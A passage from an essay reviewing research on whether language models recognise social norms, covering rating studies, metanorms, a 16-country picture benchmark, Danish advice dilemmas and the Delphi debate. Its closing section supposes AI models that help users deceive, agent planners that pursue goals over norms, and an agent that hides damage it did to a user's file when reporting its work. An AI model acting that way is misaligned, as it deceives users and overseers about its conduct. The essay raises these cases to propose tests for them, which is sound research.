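Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge whether a behaviour is appropriate are largely reporting what they think the shared standard is. They accept that a better test would ask people, as well as the models, to predict the average. It would also help to compare the models with a formula that adds a typical score for the behaviour to a typical score for the situation. Running may be fairly acceptable in general and churches fairly strict, and a model that used only such information might already do quite well.

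The errors suggest that wording sometimes skews the models' ratings. People gave mumbling at the movies a middling 4.0, but all four models rated it below 2. The researchers suggest that the models' ratings reflected the negative connotation of "mumble" and not the fact that mumbling is the politest way to talk during a film. Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class at about 2.2, although people rated it 7.9.

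The models also tended to make the same mistakes (their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60), which is another reason to be cautious about the comic's labels.

On the whole, the study supports the third premise for everyday American norms and for models of this size. It doesn't show that the models could name the right principle. A person can know that shouting at a job interview is inappropriate without being able to say whether the principle behind that is respect or self-control.

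### How others would react

People who know a norm usually also know how others would react if somebody broke it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) calls these expectations about reactions metanorms. Cristina Bicchieri, one of the researchers, includes what people think others expect in her definition of a social norm, so a model that misjudges those expectations has missed part of what makes something a norm.

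The team took 450 descriptions of bad behaviour from Social Chemistry 101, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear, and asked 871 Americans how observers would and should react. The observers could be close family and friends, acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers. The possible reactions included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person and telling an authority. Six language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

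The models predicted more punishment than people did. The smaller open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 per cent. When the question was what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to open confrontation, while people still favoured restraint. Rai and colleagues note that people may also overestimate how often others intervene, in which case the models are even further from real behaviour.

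The paper also reports that the models' average F1 for predicting what observers would do fell from 0.80 for close relations to 0.48 for strangers. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because F1 tends to fall as the predicted outcome becomes rarer. The last column below estimates the score of a program that always predicts punishment. The estimate assumes that the reported F1 is for predicting punishment. It also counts every answer except "do nothing" as punishment, which slightly overstates how common punishment was.

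| Observer | People choosing "do nothing" | Models' average F1 | Always predicting punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close family and friends | 22% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Acquaintances | 38% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Strangers | 60% | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The models' scores fall by about as much as the estimates in the last column, so the decline may only reflect how seldom strangers intervene and doesn't show that models understand strangers less well. The scores are also uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives 0.69 and 0.56 for the first two rows.

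The direct comparison of expected reactions is more convincing. A model could correctly label Goofus's queue-jumping as a failure of patience and still be wrong about whether a stranger in the queue would say anything. Correct labelling is therefore limited evidence of a model's social knowledge, but a wrong prediction about the stranger doesn't show that the model failed to recognise patience.

### Norms in 16 countries

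*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) combines two of the tests that the comic lacks, minimal changes and unfamiliar cultures. Its benchmark has 3,272 pairs of pictures about customs in 16 countries. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with four fish in one picture and three in the other. Four is unlucky there because one word for it sounds like the word for death, while three fish have no special meaning.

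A model is given one picture at a time, along with the country, and labels the behaviour as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. The two pictures in a pair never share a label, so giving the same answer every time scores zero. Random guessing scores 11 per cent.

| | Pictures | Descriptions instead of pictures |
|---|---|---|
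| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 45.3% |
| Average of the 12 best models | 18.5% | 32.4% |

Judged only by its F1 for single pictures, 55.8 per cent, Gemini would have looked much more capable. Replacing the pictures with descriptions raised the scores a good deal, so part of the difficulty was seeing what mattered. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is the larger difficulty, since even the best model got more than half of the pairs wrong when given descriptions.

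That conclusion needs some qualification. In 64 per cent of the pairs, one picture follows a norm and the other is neutral, and a model fails if it calls a polite gesture neutral. That mistake misses the norm's significance, but it wouldn't necessarily offend anybody. But the models were also poor at spotting offensive behaviour. The three that the researchers examined more closely had F1 scores of only 14 to 54 per cent for it.

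Models performed worst on countries in sub-Saharan Africa and in southern and south-eastern Asia. Annotators from each country had checked the labels, so foreign stereotypes about what counts as polite are unlikely to explain the gap. Further training on 64,000 artificial examples about other norms raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, from 14.9 to 27.7 per cent, above Gemini's. The gains were largest in the regions where models had done badly, although the score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

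These results are evidence against generalising the conclusion from American norms to all norms. A model that accurately places American behaviour on a scale from 0 to 9 may be much worse at identifying what a gift means in Vietnam.

### Advice without a list

In all the tests so far, the model answered on a scale or chose from a list. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, let models answer freely. They collected 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. One listener had found out that her partner was still seeing his former girlfriend, which he mentioned only when she asked. She wanted to know what to do, and naming honesty as a principle at stake, though easy, would not tell her.

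A language model broke each answer into separate suggestions, marked as advised or not advised, and another matched them with the panel's suggestions. If A is the number of matched pairs on which the model and the panel take the same side, and C the number on which they take opposite sides, the two measures are:

stated agreement = A / (model's suggestions + panel's suggestions)

explicit agreement = A / (A + C)

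The overall score is the average of the two. The best model, Mistral Small 3.2, scored 0.568, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.521 and Gemini 3 Flash at 0.516.

The highest possible score appears to be 0.75 rather than 1, so 0.568 may show closer agreement than it seems to. If a model and the panel make the same four suggestions, stated agreement is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5, and explicit agreement is 1, for an average of 0.75. Under the formula as printed, the score can't go higher unless one suggestion can match several others. The score of a second panel discussing the same dilemmas would give a better idea of what a good result is.

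The formula also penalises long answers. A model that repeated all eight of the panel's suggestions and added eight sensible ones of its own would have a stated agreement of only 0.33. Kostiuk and colleagues suggest that larger models diverge because their advice is longer and more detailed, so Mistral's lead may reflect brevity more than knowledge of Danish norms. Gemma 3, one of the tested models, also did the matching, although it came only second.

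The programme is a reasonable source of publicly acceptable advice, but its producers probably prefer entertaining dilemmas, and guests may avoid controversial opinions on air. The study is most useful for its method. Researchers could run a similar test with the comic by asking a model what Goofus should do next and comparing the answer with what parents suggest.

### Delphi and its critics

Some critics object to the whole enterprise of learning ethical judgments from text. The main statement comes from Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, which takes Delphi as its example. Delphi learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, and the critics assume that its training minimised cross-entropy or a similar loss. The objection can be put in four steps:

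1. At best, such a model reproduces the judgments of the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied them.
2. What most people think at a given time may be wrong.
3. A model that judges a new situation nevertheless tells its users how things ought to be, whatever its makers intended.
4. Societies correct their moral mistakes through debate, and a model can neither take part in a debate nor answer for its verdicts.

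The critics conclude that such models are unsafe however accurate they are. An earlier version of the argument, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), illustrates the second step with a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. Anyone could check the guesses against the ox's actual weight. But where most people are hostile towards Roma people, as in some parts of Europe, averaging their views would only reproduce that hostility.

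The critics also point out that the training data mix moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is sound health advice. The answer to "should I do my homework?" may depend on what the person wants, their goals or the rules, and the critics regard only the rules as an ethical matter. The same doubt applies to Gallant and his books, because the label "be responsible" doesn't show whether studying first is a duty or just a good way to pass a test.

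In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* and later statements, the Delphi team responds mainly by explaining the project's aims. The paper says that Delphi predicts people's ethical judgments, and calls it a first step towards a reliable system that learns from particular cases. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), the team later clarified that the website was only a research demonstration and changed the software to prevent racist and sexist verdicts. The team also listed as an open question which moral principles AI systems implicitly learn, which sensibly limits what the 92.8 per cent can show.

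The team's later article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), begins by noting that millions of people already use the outputs of chatbots and other AI systems to help them make decisions. If so, refusing to build models like Delphi would not stop people from getting moral advice from machines, and there is a case for studying how good that advice is. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of Delphi's answers on American politics, similarly calls the model a useful sandbox for studying how to align language models with a diverse population.

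The critics are right that adding a disclaimer to "it's wrong" doesn't make it a statistic. But the third step is much less convincing when the output is plainly a description. A prediction that Americans would rate some behaviour 6.4 out of 9 isn't an instruction to do it. Talat and colleagues accept that a representative collection of judgments might help describe a population's views, if researchers justify it against surveys and other established methods.

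Labels for the comic are descriptive in this sense, because they record which principle observers would cite. They became prescriptive, in a way, when researchers used the strip's judgements of behaviour to reward game-playing agents. The objection then applies in full, because the agents had to follow one publisher's idea of good behaviour and nobody could challenge the classifier's output.

None of this refutes the modest argument about recognition. A model may recognise what a group calls responsible even if the group is mistaken about what responsibility requires.

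### Recognising, endorsing and acting

Recognising a value is compatible with rejecting it. A swindler, for example, must know which acts look honest. Endorsing a value means treating it as a reason for or against doing something, and acting on it means basing one's choice on that reason.

A classifier's accuracy in labelling norms is little evidence that it endorses them. ALBERT reached 94.2 per cent accuracy when trained and tested on the usual norms, and 93.0 per cent when trained and tested on their opposites. It learned whichever set the researchers gave it, and its accuracy on the reversed norms is no reason to think that it had come to disapprove of tipping.

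When a language model gives advice, we can observe the advice as well as the labels. If a user wants to hide a mistake from a friend, a model can label the situation "be honest" and then write the cover story. A model that endorses honesty in a practical sense should at least raise the matter, and should not drop it as soon as the user objects.

An agent can also recognise a norm and give good advice about it, but fail to follow it while pursuing a goal. In NormAct, AI planners reached their goals far more often than they followed the relevant norm. Even when an agent complies, the principle may not be why it acted.

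Researchers could test these abilities separately by giving one system the same situations in three forms. In the broken camera example, the system would first name the principle the boy follows when he owns up. It would then advise a boy who has broken his father's camera and not yet told him. Finally, it would work as an agent that has damaged a user's file and must report on its work. Only the last two forms would show whether the principle affects what the system recommends or does. To measure how far the system's conduct falls short of its labelling, researchers could count the situations in which it names honesty correctly but then hides the damage.
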